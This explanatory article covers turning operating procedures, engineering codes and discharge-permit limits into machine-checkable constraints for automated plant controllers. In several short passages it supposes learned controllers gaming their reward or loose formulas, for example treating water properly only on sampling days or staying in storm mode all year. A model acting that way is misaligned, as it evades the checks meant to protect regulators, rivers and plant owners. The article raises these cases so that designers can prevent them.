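# Standard operating procedures as constraints on automated decision systems

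## Procedures, industry practice and legal limits: what each requires of a controller

A standard operating procedure (SOP) is a written, approved instruction for a task that gives the steps, their order, and the limits to stay within. Chemical plants, water utilities and telephone networks all run on SOPs, and the companies that own them must also follow accepted industry practice and the law. For a long time only people read these rules, and they could fill a gap with common sense or call a supervisor. When an automated system takes over some of the decisions, someone has to turn the rules into constraints, which are restrictions on its choices that a machine can apply. That person needs to know where each rule came from, because a limit written by a shift supervisor and a limit set by federal law can look identical in a configuration file.

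### A controller on one small plant

In the last stage of treatment at some sewage works, a pump adds chlorine to a tank of treated water to kill the remaining bacteria before the water runs into a river. Too little chlorine lets live bacteria reach the river, while too much leaves chlorine in the water (the "residual") that poisons fish. The *NH Medium WWTF General Permit* (2026), a discharge permit for wastewater works in New Hampshire, limits both the bacteria and the residual. On any one day the water may contain at most 406 *E. coli* bacteria per 100 millilitres and 0.31 milligrams of residual chlorine per litre. The limits on the monthly averages are 126 and 0.18.

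A controller is any automated system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. Here it observes the water flow, the temperature and the reading of a chlorine analyser, and chooses the pump speed for the next minute. Its policy is the mapping from observations to actions. An engineer can write the policy by hand ("if the residual falls below 0.10, speed the pump up by 5 percent") or use reinforcement learning, which trains the controller to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that the designers assign to each outcome. The training program isn't given the correct pump speed, so it tries different speeds, preferably in a simulator, and shifts the policy towards the choices that led to more reward over the long run.

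Suppose the designers reward nothing except saving chlorine. The best policy is then to switch the pump off. They could subtract points for bacteria, but that puts a price on bacteria, and if chlorine becomes expensive enough the controller will pay it. A constraint removes options before the scoring starts. If pump speeds between 20 and 60 percent keep both readings legal at the present flow, the controller picks the cheapest speed in that range, and no saving, however large, makes 15 percent available. (Engineers call this a hard constraint; a soft one tolerates some breach, at a cost or up to an allowance.)

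### Steps and limits

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Introduction to Operating Procedures* defines operating procedures as written instructions that list the steps for a task and describe how to perform them. It also calls for a "safe operating envelope", even in a pilot plant, which exists to try things out. An SOP therefore has a sequence of steps and a set of operating limits, which are bounds that measured quantities must stay within during operation.

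A controller can check a limit at any moment by comparing it with a sensor reading, but to follow a sequence it must keep track of how far the work has progressed. The limits often depend on the step, too. *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), notes that starting up or shutting down a unit calls for different parameters from normal operation, and that the instructions need to make the difference clear. A controller with a single temperature range would either block every startup or allow too wide a range during normal operation.

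Startups and shutdowns are also where much of the danger lies. Batres, Soutter and colleagues, in *Operating procedure synthesis*, a review of attempts to generate procedures by computer, cite Japanese statistics for 1952 to 1990 in which 46 percent of accidents at petrochemical plants happened during such transitions. They treat a procedure as a path. The plant begins in a state x₀, has to reach a state x_goal, and every state x along the way must satisfy

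g(x) ≤ 0

where g is a list of inequalities for safety, process and mechanical limits. For the chlorine tank one entry in the list would be "residual minus 0.31".

In one example, a plant that mixes methane with chlorine has to switch on a compressor, a heater, a methane feed and a chlorine feed. There are three safety constraints: the heater may not start while the compressor is off, the two gases should not mix while the system is cold, and methane should not be added to chlorine. A planning program from 1987 proposed the order compressor, heater, methane, chlorine, but the constraints alone allow two other orders. The methane feed can also start before the compressor, or between the compressor and the heater, as long as the heater follows the compressor and chlorine comes last.

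An engineer who wrote the program's answer as an SOP would therefore have recorded one of three acceptable orders. The SOP alone would restrict a controller more than these hazards require. With only the three constraints, a controller might choose an order that nobody at the plant has approved, and the engineers may have had an unwritten fourth reason for heating before adding the methane. I doubt many plant managers would consider the constraints the real rule, since the sequence is what somebody reviewed and signed.

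### The operator's own procedure

In the United States, the main text on procedures for plants that handle dangerous chemicals is a federal regulation, 29 CFR 1910.119, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR). It applies above set quantities of listed substances. The sewage works would be covered if a private company ran it and stored enough chlorine gas there.

Paragraph (f) obliges the employer to "develop and implement written operating procedures". The procedures must give the steps for seven phases of operation, from the first startup through normal and temporary running to emergency shutdown and the restart afterwards. They must also give the operating limits, the consequences of deviating from them, and the steps required to correct or avoid a deviation. On the chlorine line, a limit might be a minimum feed pressure. If the pressure falls below it, water can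 flow back into the line and form acid, which attacks the pipe. The corrective step is to close a particular valve. A programmer who copies only the pressure into the controller leaves out how serious a breach is and what to do about it.

Paragraph (d) requires the employer to compile safe upper and lower limits for such things as temperatures, pressures, flows and compositions, along with an evaluation of what happens outside them. The procedures must be consistent with that compilation, so there should be an engineering document that explains the reason for the limit in the SOP. Anyone encoding the limit would do well to read that document first.

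According to AIChE, operators and process engineers often write the procedures together, and supervisors, engineers and managers often help review and approve them. The company can therefore change its own rule, but the person on shift usually cannot, and neither can the controller. Paragraph (l) requires management of change, a formal review before anyone alters procedures, equipment or technology. Paragraph (f) requires the employer to certify every year that the procedures are current and accurate.

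Written procedures vary greatly in precision. *Avoid the Next Disaster with Smarter Operating Procedures*, an article in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, notes that no legal criteria define an effective procedure and gives examples of the usual vagueness. An instruction to have the level in a drum "above 30%" before starting a pump should give a range, 30% to 40%. An instruction to turn a valve "slowly" should give a rate, such as two turns every three minutes. The article is written for people, but its advice is even more useful for a controller, because an experienced operator knows that "above 30%" was never meant to include 95%, while a learned policy will go to 95% if the reward is higher there.

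Paragraph (f) also requires the procedure to state the conditions that call for an emergency shutdown and to assign responsibility for it to qualified operators, so a company that automates the shutdown must still name the people responsible. OSHA's non-mandatory guidance adds that where computers control the process, the operating instructions need to describe the software's logic, because the operator may not otherwise see it. This is reasonable for a hand-written policy of forty lines, but it is not obvious what a company could write for a policy produced by reinforcement learning, which consists of many thousands of numerical weights.

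A breach of the SOP is primarily an internal matter, but it can also become a regulatory one. The company must develop *and implement* the procedures, so if it writes down a limit and then lets its controller exceed it, it has a problem with the regulator even if nothing leaks.

### Industry practice

The second source of rules is what engineers in the field generally accept as good work. Paragraph (d) requires a company to show in writing that its equipment meets "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices" (RAGAGEP), but the requirement names no standard. In *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement*, Galassi (2016), as OSHA's director of enforcement, explained to inspectors what can qualify. Examples include codes that states and cities have adopted into law, consensus documents from bodies such as the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, and industry publications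 such as the Chlorine Institute's pamphlets. A company's internal standards can also qualify if they represent accepted good practice. Galassi does not rank these sources, and the employer chooses among them.

Plant staff cannot edit a published code, but they can choose another. Galassi mentions two documents on installing relief valves, one American and one international, with similar but not identical requirements; OSHA accepts either. But picking single provisions from several documents may leave a hazard uncontrolled, because committees write their requirements as packages. A company that applies a code outside its intended field, such as refrigeration practice in a refinery, risks a citation. A newer edition does not bind existing equipment unless the new clauses are explicitly retroactive. A controller's constraints therefore need to specify the document and edition, because "industry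 practice" is too vague.

The duty in paragraph (d) is also limited to equipment, and the related duties in paragraph (j) concern inspection and testing, so neither makes general advice about running a process legally binding. Paragraph (j) does list "controls" among the equipment it covers, with sensors, alarms and interlocks as examples. The devices a controller uses to monitor and act on a process therefore need inspection and testing in line with good practice, whether or not the software connecting them does.

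How binding a provision in a standard is depends on its verb. "Shall" marks a requirement, from which deviation is not permissible (Miesner and Mattiuzzo, 2015). "Should" marks a recommendation, which the ISO/IEC (2004) directives for drafting international standards define as a course of action that is "preferred but not necessarily required". "May" marks an action that is permitted within the limits of the document.

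Galassi explains how these verbs affect enforcement. If a company departs from an applicable "shall" in the standard it has adopted, OSHA presumes a violation, and the company gets a chance to explain why its approach is still good practice. If it ignores a "should", OSHA presumes nothing, but the inspector looks at whether the alternative meets accepted practice and whether the company has documented that its equipment complies. Omitting a "should" from a controller or encoding it as an absolute prohibition would therefore be a poor choice. A sensible encoding makes the recommended action the default and lets the controller depart from it only for reasons that the engineers have accepted in advance. "May" adds no restriction, so the programmer leaves the action available.

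Negative forms are easy to misread. A later edition of the same drafting directives, which Metanorma hosts, replaced "need not" with "may not" as the negative form of permission. Under that convention, "the operator may not take a second sample" means that the operator is free to skip the second sample, whereas in ordinary legal English it forbids the operator from taking one. Someone who encodes rules from both a standard that follows this convention and a statute therefore has to interpret "may not" differently in each.

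### The legal limit

Regulation 1910.119 is law, but it contains hardly any numbers for running a plant and requires companies to determine their own. Environmental permits do supply numbers. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Authorization to Discharge under the National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System* (2025) covers a treatment works at Cherokee, North Carolina, that discharges into the Oconaluftee River. It caps ammonia at 7.0 milligrams per litre as a monthly average and 10.5 as a daily maximum, and requires one 24-hour composite sample a week, taken after final treatment and before the water mixes with the river.

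Legal limits are by far the most exact of the three sources, and they even specify how to calculate compliance. The monthly *E. coli* limit at Cherokee is 126 per 100 millilitres as a geometric mean. Four weekly readings of 60, 60, 60 and 400 have an ordinary average of 145, which is above 126, but their geometric mean is about 96, which is within the limit. A programmer who used the ordinary average would therefore hold the plant to a limit that the law does not set.

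When a limit applies to a monthly average, whether today's action is lawful also depends on the rest of the month. In the chlorine tank example, a residual of 0.30 is under the daily maximum of 0.31. But if the plant runs at 0.30 for ten days of a thirty-day month, the other twenty days have to average 0.12 to keep the monthly average at 0.18. A controller that receives only the current reading cannot determine whether 0.30 is acceptable.

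A controller whose reward depends on weekly laboratory results could learn to comply on sampling day and treat the wastewater less thoroughly on the other six. On paper, the Cherokee permit prevents this. The plant must take additional samples whenever a discharge may reasonably be expected to cause a violation that a routine sample would probably miss. If it monitors more often than the permit requires, using approved test methods, it must include those results in its reports. Because the limit applies all week, the designers should train and test the controller to meet it every day.

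Only the regulator can change the limit. The company can apply for a modification, and it must apply for a new permit by November 2029 because the present one expires in April 2030. EPA must reopen the permit if certain federal standards become stricter than its terms, so the encoded limit can tighten before the permit expires. General regulations change more slowly. OSHA's rule on isolating machines from their energy supply during maintenance dates from 1989. According to Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026), OSHA plans to propose an update by November, which would probably cover computer-based controls.

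According to EPA's manual for permit writers (2015), non-compliance with a permit violates the Clean Water Act and is grounds for enforcement action, for terminating the permit or for refusing to renew it. A company cannot argue in its defence that it would have had to halt or reduce its activity to comply. Outside some narrow emergency provisions, stopping is legally one of the available actions, so designers should enable the controller to stop the activity or call someone who can.

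### An internal limit tighter than the permit

The three sources overlap, most often when a company sets a stricter limit than the law does. For example, suppose a permit limits the daily residual to 0.31 and the company's SOP limits it to 0.25. Heavy rain raises the bacteria count, and the controller calculates that a residual of 0.28 would bring it down again. That residual would comply with the permit but violate the SOP.

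The controller may operate anywhere up to the SOP's limit of 0.25, because the company has approved that whole range. Values between 0.25 and 0.31 are lawful, but the controller may use them only if someone with authority over the SOP permits it. Nobody at the company can authorize values above 0.31, the legal limit.

The SOP's margin below the permit limit allows for analyser drift, the delay before a dose shows up in the reading, and overshoot by the old equipment. If a new controller is more precise, keeping the same margin could waste capacity. Suppose the daily residual used to scatter around its target with a standard deviation of 0.02, so that a target ceiling of 0.25 left three standard deviations below the permit limit. If the new controller halves the scatter to 0.01, a ceiling of 0.28 leaves the same three. This is a good argument for changing the SOP but not for letting the controller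 ignore it, because the calculation assumes that the margin's only purpose was to keep the residual within the permit limit. The controller cannot verify that assumption, and the margin may have had another purpose, such as addressing a complaint from a fish farm downstream.

The legal effect of a breach in that space depends on which law applies. For water, a federal provision reprinted by J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher, treats compliance with a permit during its term as compliance, for enforcement purposes, with the main discharge sections of the Clean Water Act. A single residual reading of 0.28 breaks the company's rule but does not violate the permit limit. The company also has a general duty to operate its treatment systems properly at all times, under permit regulations reproduced by NOAA, so a habit of ignoring its own procedures would reflect badly on it.

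In process safety, by contrast, Galassi tells inspectors that employers who meet the applicable industry practice but not their own stricter internal requirements may still be open to citation. A company can be cited for not carrying out stricter test procedures that it set itself. Equipment outside the limits in the company's own safety information counts as deficient, and the company has to correct it before further use or make operation safe in the meantime. Suppose the industry code allows a certain pressure in the chlorine storage vessel and the company, after a hazard analysis, set its acceptable limit 10 percent lower. A controller that lets the pressure exceed the company's limit can put the company in breach of federal law even if the pressure stays within the code. Galassi compares internal rules with industry practice and does not discuss permits, so his reasoning should not be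 applied to the residual in the river.

Both cases appear on the screen as a tighter limit inside a looser one. They differ in why the company set the tighter limit and which regulation underlies it, and a controller cannot determine either from the limit alone.

### Source and owner

Each constraint in a controller should therefore carry labels for its source and owner as well as its value. The source label should give the exact paragraph, edition or permit number, and the owner label should name the person or body with authority to change the constraint. Records for the chlorine plant might look like this, with all examples invented except the permit limit.

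| Constraint | Source | Owner | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual chlorine at most 0.31 mg/L on any day | Discharge permit | EPA | EPA modifies or reissues the permit |
| Residual chlorine at most 0.25 mg/L | Plant SOP, as a margin below the permit | Plant manager | The company reviews and reissues the SOP |
| Storage pressure 10 percent below the code's maximum | Plant safety information, after a hazard analysis | Head of process safety | Management of change, with a fresh look at the hazard |
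| No automatic dosing while a test of the shut-off valve is overdue | Plant SOP; the test interval follows an adopted industry code | Engineer responsible for the valve | The company documents another applicable practice for the interval and revises the SOP |
| Pump speed changes by at most 5 percent a minute | A "should" in the plant SOP | Shift supervisor, by delegation in the SOP | The supervisor decides and records the reason |

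If each constraint is labeled with its source, a controller with no permitted action left can at least send its request to the right person, and the engineer on call does not have to guess which of the five numbers are negotiable. The labels also show which constraints to review when a rule changes. For example, EPA (2026) has proposed revising the good-practice provisions in its accident-prevention rule and realigning that rule with OSHA's. A company that had recorded its sources could list the affected constraints in minutes.

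Some constraints in an old plant will have no traceable source. For example, the person who entered a limit in 1998 may have since retired. The cautious course is to keep the limit in force and assign it an owner, who must find out what it was for before any person or training run can change it.

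## Turning a written rule into a mathematical constraint

One sentence in a manual can often be translated into two or three different formulas. A controller that maximizes reward will use whatever its formula permits, so the engineer who picks the formula decides how the plant may run.

An invented wastewater works makes the choices concrete. Sewage arrives in an inlet well, a concrete pit below ground. Three pumps lift it into tanks where bacteria remove ammonia, and the treated water flows to a river. A controller runs the pumps and the air supply that the bacteria need. The operating manual contains five rules:

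1. Keep the level in the inlet well between 1.2 and 3.0 metres.
2. Start no pump more than six times an hour.
3. Open the discharge valve and confirm it before starting the pump.
4. Keep the monthly mean of ammonia in the treated water at or below 2.0 milligrams per litre.
5. In wet weather, run in storm mode.

### A bound on the level

If h(t) is the level in metres at time t, the first rule becomes

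1.2 ≤ h(t) ≤ 3.0 for every t

The level is part of the plant's state, the set of quantities that determine how the plant will respond next. The controller can change the level only by commanding the pumps, and the result also depends on the inflow and the size of the well. The rule is therefore a state constraint, which restricts what happens in the plant as a result of the controller's commands. An action constraint, such as "run no pump above 95 percent speed", restricts the commands themselves, so a program can check it before sending them.

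A state constraint needs a prediction. Suppose the well has a floor area of 40 square metres and the controller decides once a minute. With flows in cubic metres per second,

h(next) = h(now) + 60 × (inflow − pumping) / 40

At a level of 2.95, an inflow of 0.20 and a pumping rate of 0.15, the level a minute later is 3.025. A program that only compared the present reading with the limit would not have detected the problem. Solving the inequality gives a minimum pumping rate of 0.167, which the controller can check before it acts. This minimum depends on the inflow forecast, though. If a cloudburst raises the inflow to 0.25 during that minute, the level reaches 3.075 even with pumping at 0.167.

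Process engineers treat constraints on commands differently from constraints on process states. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (Pan, Petsagkourakis et al., 2020) requires every command to lie in a permitted set, but requires the states to stay within their limits only with high probability, because random disturbances act on the states and not on the commands.

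The water balance is also unusually easy to turn into a constraint, because it is a formula. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a constraint explicit if it has a closed-form expression that a program can evaluate, and implicit if a program has to learn a function to check it. There is no exact formula for how the bacteria will respond to the air supply, so a controller that has to predict tomorrow's ammonia needs a model fitted to records, and the constraint is only as reliable as that model.

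### A count of pump starts

Each start sends a surge of current through the motor and heats it, which is the usual reason for a rule like the second one. But "an hour" has two readings. A program that counts by the clock resets to zero at 15:00. It would allow six starts between 14:50 and 15:00 and six more by 15:10, which makes twelve in twenty minutes. If s(k) is 1 when the pump starts in minute k and 0 otherwise, the reading that protects the motor is

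s(t−59) + s(t−58) + … + s(t) ≤ 6 for every minute t, and for each pump separately

The words "no pump" also matter, because they apply the limit to each pump separately. With three pumps, the works may make eighteen starts an hour in total. A programmer who applied the limit to the sum over all the pumps would have cut that to six.

A simpler encoding would require ten minutes between two starts of the same pump. That limits the pump to six starts in any hour, but it also forbids two starts five minutes apart, which the manual allows. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) calls such a substitute a conservative approximation, meaning that every policy that satisfies the substitute also satisfies the original, but not the reverse. This is a reasonable choice when the original is hard to compute. Here the original is easy to compute,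 and the substitute would reduce the works' flexibility when the inflow is changing fast.

Legal limits use the same form. For plants that release water in batches, the US permit regulations in the eCFR give the example of at most one batch every three weeks. The same passage includes example limits of 100 kilograms of zinc per batch and 2 kilograms per minute, so a single discharge can be subject to limits on a count, a sum and a rate.

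### An order of events

The valve rule is about sequence. Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements of this sort, in which "always", "eventually" and "until" are operators with exact meanings. Signal temporal logic (STL) applies them to measured signals and attaches time intervals to them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, set out the standard definitions:

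- G φ ("always φ"): φ holds at every moment.
- F[0,30] φ ("within 30 seconds φ"): φ holds at some moment in the next 30 seconds.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ"): ψ holds at some moment, and φ holds at every moment before that.

Let *start* mean that the controller commands the pump to start, and *open* that the position switch on the valve shows it fully open. The word "before" suggests

(not *start*) U *open*

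This is a poor encoding. Once the valve has opened for the first time, the formula is satisfied for good, so Monday's opening would cover a start against a closed valve on Tuesday. "Until" also demands that the valve open eventually, which means that a works that leaves the pump idle all week breaks the rule. A better formula is

G (*start* → *open*)

where the arrow stands for "if … then". It covers every start, and an idle pump complies.

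The word "confirm" is the reason for using the position switch. A formula based on the controller's own command to open would be satisfied by a valve that had jammed. How long should the controller wait for the switch? The manual does not say, and someone with authority over the procedure has to supply a figure. With 30 seconds, and with *command* for the order to open the valve, an engineer might write G (*command* → F[0,30] *open*). But a jammed valve breaks this formula whatever the controller does. A version that the controller can always keep gives it something to do instead:

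G (*start* → *open*) and G (*command* → F[0,30] (*open* or *alarm*))

In words, the controller never starts the pump unless the switch shows the valve open at that moment, and within 30 seconds of every command to open the valve, either the switch shows it open or the controller has raised an alarm.

Neither half covers a valve that closes while the pump is running. The manual was probably meant to prevent that too, but doing so takes another rule, G (*running* → *open*). The start rule constrains an action by making the start command unavailable while the valve is shut. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) writes this as a set of permitted commands U(x) that depends on the state x. The running rule has to constrain the state instead, because a valve can drift shut without any command.

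Longer procedures need more operators. *Robustness Measures and Monitors for Time Window Temporal Logic* (2023) uses a language with a "hold" operator for conditions that must last a given time, a "within" operator for tasks that must fit into a time window, and a dot that joins one task to the next. The language can express "Hold the valve open for 5 seconds, then run the pump for 60 seconds, all within two minutes" in one short line. A twenty-step startup procedure would join more tasks in the same way.

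The counting rule for the pumps can also be written in temporal logic. In *Metric Temporal Logic with Counting*, Madnani, Krishna and Pandya (2015) add an operator that counts how many times something happens in an interval. Rule 2 then becomes "always, fewer than seven starts in the next sixty minutes". They prove that some counting rules cannot be expressed in the timed logic they began with.

### Time spent outside a limit

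For the inlet well, STL gives a margin, known as robustness, as well as a verdict of true or false. For "the level is at most 3.0", the margin is 3.0 minus the level, so a level of 2.6 metres has a margin of 0.4. For two conditions joined by "and", it is the smaller of the two margins. For "always", it is the smallest margin over the whole period, so a day on which the level peaked at 3.1 metres has a margin of −0.1.

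However, a day with one minute at 3.1 gets the same score as a day with six hours at 3.1. Chen and colleagues list this as a drawback of the standard definition, which cannot distinguish a single glitch from repeated violations. Some written rules depend on that distinction, and Chen and colleagues' main example is IEEE 1547-2018, a standard for connecting solar plants, batteries and other small generators to the grid. A generator may never push the instantaneous voltage above 2.0 times its nominal peak. It may exceed 1.7 times the peak, but only for 1.6 milliseconds in total within any minute, and lower thresholds have longer allowances. Chen and colleagues add an operator that sums the time during which a condition holds, so that all of these limits can be written in one line.

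They maintain that plain STL cannot express such a rule. That is slightly too strong for a sampled signal, because a formula could list every permitted combination of samples. But their example has 600,000 samples in a minute, so writing that formula would be impractical. For the inlet well, the logical operator would allow a rule such as "above 2.8 metres for at most ten minutes a day", which staff might find more sensible than a single limit of 3.0 metres.

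### A monthly average

Suppose that the ammonia rule comes from a US discharge permit. The eCFR defines an average monthly limit over a calendar month, and the copy of the regulations at NOAA has the full arithmetic: add up the daily discharges measured during the month and divide by the number measured. If the works measures every day of a 30-day month, and a(k) is the reading on day k, then

(a(1) + a(2) + … + a(30)) / 30 ≤ 2.0

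The sum may therefore reach 60. If the first 20 days average 2.3, they have used 46, which leaves 14 for the remaining ten days, or 1.4 a day. If the first 20 days average 1.7, they have used 34, and the remaining days may average 2.6. A reading of 2.2 on day 21 is well above the allowed average in the first case but below it in the second, so the controller has to track the running total, as it does with the chlorine residual.

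The calendar month creates a problem similar to that of the clock hour for the pumps. The works could run at 1.0 for the first half of April and 3.0 for the second half, then at 3.0 for the first 15 days of May and low enough afterwards to bring May's mean to 2.0. Both months would comply, even though the river had received 3.0 for thirty consecutive days. The purpose of the pump rule justified a moving window. Here the law fixes the window, so an engineer who replaced it with a moving one would be adding a company rule to the permit. That may well be a good idea, but the record of sources should attribute the rule to the company.

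Wachi and colleagues prove that a limit on a sum is equivalent to a limit at every step, provided the controller keeps track of what they call the remaining safety budget. Without discounting, a weighting explained further on, it works like a bank balance:

budget(1) = 60
a(k) ≤ budget(k) on every day k
budget(k+1) = budget(k) − a(k)

On the morning of day 21, the remaining budget is 14. This figure is exact, but it provides guidance very late. A reading of 13 that day would be within the budget but would leave only 1 for the other nine days. If the bacteria can never get the water below 1.0, those nine days will use at least 9, so the real limit for day 21 is 5. If they can never get it below 1.5, the last ten days will use at least 15, so the constraint is already infeasible by the end of day 20, meaning that no available action can satisfy it. An encoding of a monthly limit should therefore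 include an estimate of the lowest reading the plant can achieve.

### A condition on a mode

With *wet* for wet weather and *storm* for storm mode, the last rule becomes

G (*wet* → *storm*)

The people who know the works have to decide what counts as wet weather, because the formula can't define it. Even with an agreed definition, the arrow requires storm mode in wet weather but allows any mode in dry weather, so a controller that stays in storm mode all year satisfies the formula. Suppose storm mode lets the well rise to 3.4 metres. When the well is fuller, the pumps lift the water a shorter distance and use less electricity, so a controller rewarded for saving energy would have a reason to stay in storm mode permanently. The intended rule is surely "in wet weather and only then", which is the formula G (*wet* ↔ *storm*).

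A mode also changes other constraints. The upper bound on the well now depends on the mode, 3.0 in one and 3.4 in the other. Wachi and colleagues give a separate formulation for limits that vary over time, such as changing speed limits on a road.

### What the controller has to remember

The rules differ in how much of the past they need.

| Rule | Form | What the controller must remember |
|---|---|---|
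| Well level | Bound on a state | Nothing beyond present readings |
| Pump starts | Count over a moving hour | The times of each pump's last six starts |
| Valve before pump | Order of events | Whether a command to open is pending, and since when |
| Monthly ammonia | Average over a calendar month | The running total and the day of the month |
| Storm mode | Condition on a mode | The present mode, and a timer if the mode should outlast the rain |

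Reinforcement learning usually assumes the Markov property. As Pan and colleagues put it, what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on the history. A monthly average seems to violate this. The standard remedy is to include the relevant history in the state, so that the controller observes "ammonia 2.2, day 21, budget 14" and not just "ammonia 2.2". If the designers leave the history out, more training will not help, because the policy has to respond to the same ammonia reading in the same way in a good month and a bad one.

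### Hard constraints and chances

A hard constraint must hold at every moment. The controller can guarantee this for the pump starts and the valve because it can always withhold a command, whatever the weather. But when the inflow exceeds what all three pumps together can lift, the well level will pass 3.0 metres under any controller. Making the level a hard constraint therefore assumes that rain will never bring in more water than the pumps can lift.

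The alternative is a soft constraint, and one form that its allowance can take is a probability. A probabilistic constraint, also called a chance constraint, might require

P(1.2 ≤ h(t) ≤ 3.0) ≥ 0.99 for each hour t

Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (2024), in *PC-Gym*, a set of simulated chemical processes for testing controllers, state their constraints in this way, one for each time step. Pan and colleagues use a joint constraint, which applies to the whole run:

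P(1.2 ≤ h(t) ≤ 3.0 in every hour of the run) ≥ 0.99

The second is much stricter. If each hour of a day has a 99 percent chance of staying in range and the hours are independent, the chance of a day without any breach is 0.99 to the power 24, or about 79 percent. Real hours aren't independent, because one storm can push several in a row out of range, so the true figure would be higher. Wachi and colleagues describe a workaround that doesn't require independence. The chance of at least one breach is never more than the sum of the hourly chances, so an hourly risk of 0.04 percent keeps the daily risk below 1 percent. This limit is more cautious than necessary, because the sum counts a storm once for every hour it lasts.

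### Expected cost

Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning uses a weaker form of allowance. It builds on the Markov decision process, a model of repeated decisions with states, actions, rewards, and probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, treats a controller that minimises one cost while keeping other costs below given limits. Papers on reinforcement learning usually replace the minimised cost with a maximised reward. The controller's policy π then has to

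maximise E[ r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + … ]

subject to E[ c(0) + γ·c(1) + γ²·c(2) + … ] ≤ d

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, c(t) is the cost, and d is the allowance. E is the expected value, the average over all the ways the run could turn out by chance. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. A problem with several rules has a separate cost and allowance for each.

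To encode the well level in this form, let c(t) be 1 in every hour in which the level is out of range and 0 otherwise, set γ to 1, and take a year as the run. Allowing the level to be out of range for 1 percent of hours then gives d = 87.6 hours. The formula doesn't require those hours to be spread over the year, so the well could stay above 3.0 metres for more than three and a half days during a single storm without violating the constraint. Operators who agreed to "99 percent compliance" probably expected scattered violations of a few minutes each.

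Using an expected value creates another gap between the written rule and the constraint, because the constraint limits only the average over possible years. A policy that has no bad hours in nine years out of ten and 876 in the tenth also averages 87.6, so it complies even though the well is out of range for more than five weeks in the bad year.

This form is wrong for the ammonia rule. A policy whose monthly mean is 1.7 in half the months and 2.3 in the other half has an expected mean of 2.0, so it satisfies the constraint. But the permit applies to each month, so the works would violate it about six times a year.

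Discounting makes the problem worse, because a controller can satisfy the constraint by postponing breaches. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per hour, a breach three weeks from now has less than 1 percent of the weight of one today. Under a permit, a breach at the end of the month counts as much as one at the start. *FISAR* (2020) and Wachi and colleagues both note that the costs can have a different discount factor from the rewards, and for most written rules the right factor for the costs is 1.

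### Closing the gap

Wachi and colleagues list a stricter version of the sum, in which the total cost must stay within the allowance with probability 1, in every run rather than on average. This is the correct form for the ammonia rule. Another option replaces the expected value with a measure of the bad cases. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) mentions one such measure for constrained problems of this type, conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst share of outcomes. In the ten-year example, the worst tenth of the years averages 876 bad hours, so a limit of 87.6 on this measure would rule the policy out.

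The engineer can also set the allowance to zero. *FISAR* shows that a rule for every step is equivalent to a limit of 0 on the undiscounted sum of costs, where each breach has a cost of 1. Because costs cannot be negative, the expected total can be zero only if the probability of any breach is zero. The framework can therefore express a hard constraint, though whether any policy satisfies it again depends on the rain.

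Wachi and colleagues observe that constraints which must hold with probability 1 usually increase safety and reduce reward. At the works, keeping every month below 2.0 means aiming for perhaps 1.7, which takes more air and electricity.

Some rules permit a limited number of failures, and the engineer should then encode that allowance and not present anything stricter as the law's requirement. The European Union's *Council Directive of 21 May 1991 concerning urban waste water treatment* (1991), which the EU recast in 2024, has a table that sets how many samples may fail in a year, based on how many are taken. This limits the count of actual failing samples over a year, rather than the probability of failure or an expected cost, although "a few failures are acceptable" could describe all three.

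### Statistical and hard safety, in training and afterwards

In their 2025 survey, Bloor and colleagues sort safety requirements along two dimensions. The first separates statistical safety, where the constraints hold in expectation, from hard safety, where they hold at every time step. The second separates safety in training, while the controller is still trying things out, from safety in deployment, when the policy is finished. A controller for the inlet well could flood the pump room twice during training and still meet its 1 percent allowance once trained.

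They judge that process plants typically need hard safety in both periods, while the standard methods mainly offer statistical safety for the finished policy. They add that satisfying constraints only in expectation is usually not enough for engineering systems. Pan and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2020, but two people worked on both papers, so this is not independent confirmation. The calculation of 87.6 hours does support them independently. It is more doubtful that every constraint in a plant needs hard safety, since the works could tolerate a well level of 3.02 metres for a minute but could hardly tolerate a pump being started against a closed valve.

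When Wachi and colleagues made their survey, few algorithms for expected-cost constraints guaranteed safety during training. Of those they list that learn by live interaction, only one has a proven safety guarantee during training, and several of the best known have no proven guarantee at all. Guarantees during training are much more common among methods whose constraints apply at every step.

More recent work has tried to extend expected-cost guarantees to the training period. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires every policy the learner uses, from the first episode on, to keep its expected cost within the allowance, and presents a theorem that this holds with high probability. The paper notes that this requirement does not bound the cost of each individual run. If the theorem's probability were 95 percent for the inlet well, there would be a 95 percent chance that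 the learner never uses a policy whose average number of bad hours exceeds the allowance. A buyer could easily mistake this for the chance that the water stays below 3.0 metres, which the theorem does not give.

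## How people and language models translate rule texts into code

Almost every rule in the wastewater works' manual left something for the engineer to decide. Encoding a rule, which means writing it in a form that a machine can check, is therefore partly interpretation. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, treat this as generally accepted for statutes. In experiments, interpretations have differed widely even for a rule as plain as a speed limit.

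### What an encoder has to fill in

Suppose the storm mode rule is entry 4.3 in the works' manual: "In wet weather, run in storm mode, except as provided in 4.7. Return to normal mode when conditions allow."

"Wet weather" is vague. A programmer with a rain gauge might define it as any time the gauge registers rain, while a programmer with a flow meter might define it as an inflow above 0.20 cubic metres per second. Both definitions fit the wording of the rule, but if a storm ends at 14:00 and water from the far end of the sewers keeps arriving until 17:00, the first program leaves storm mode three hours before the second. When snow melts on a dry day, the first program never enters storm mode.

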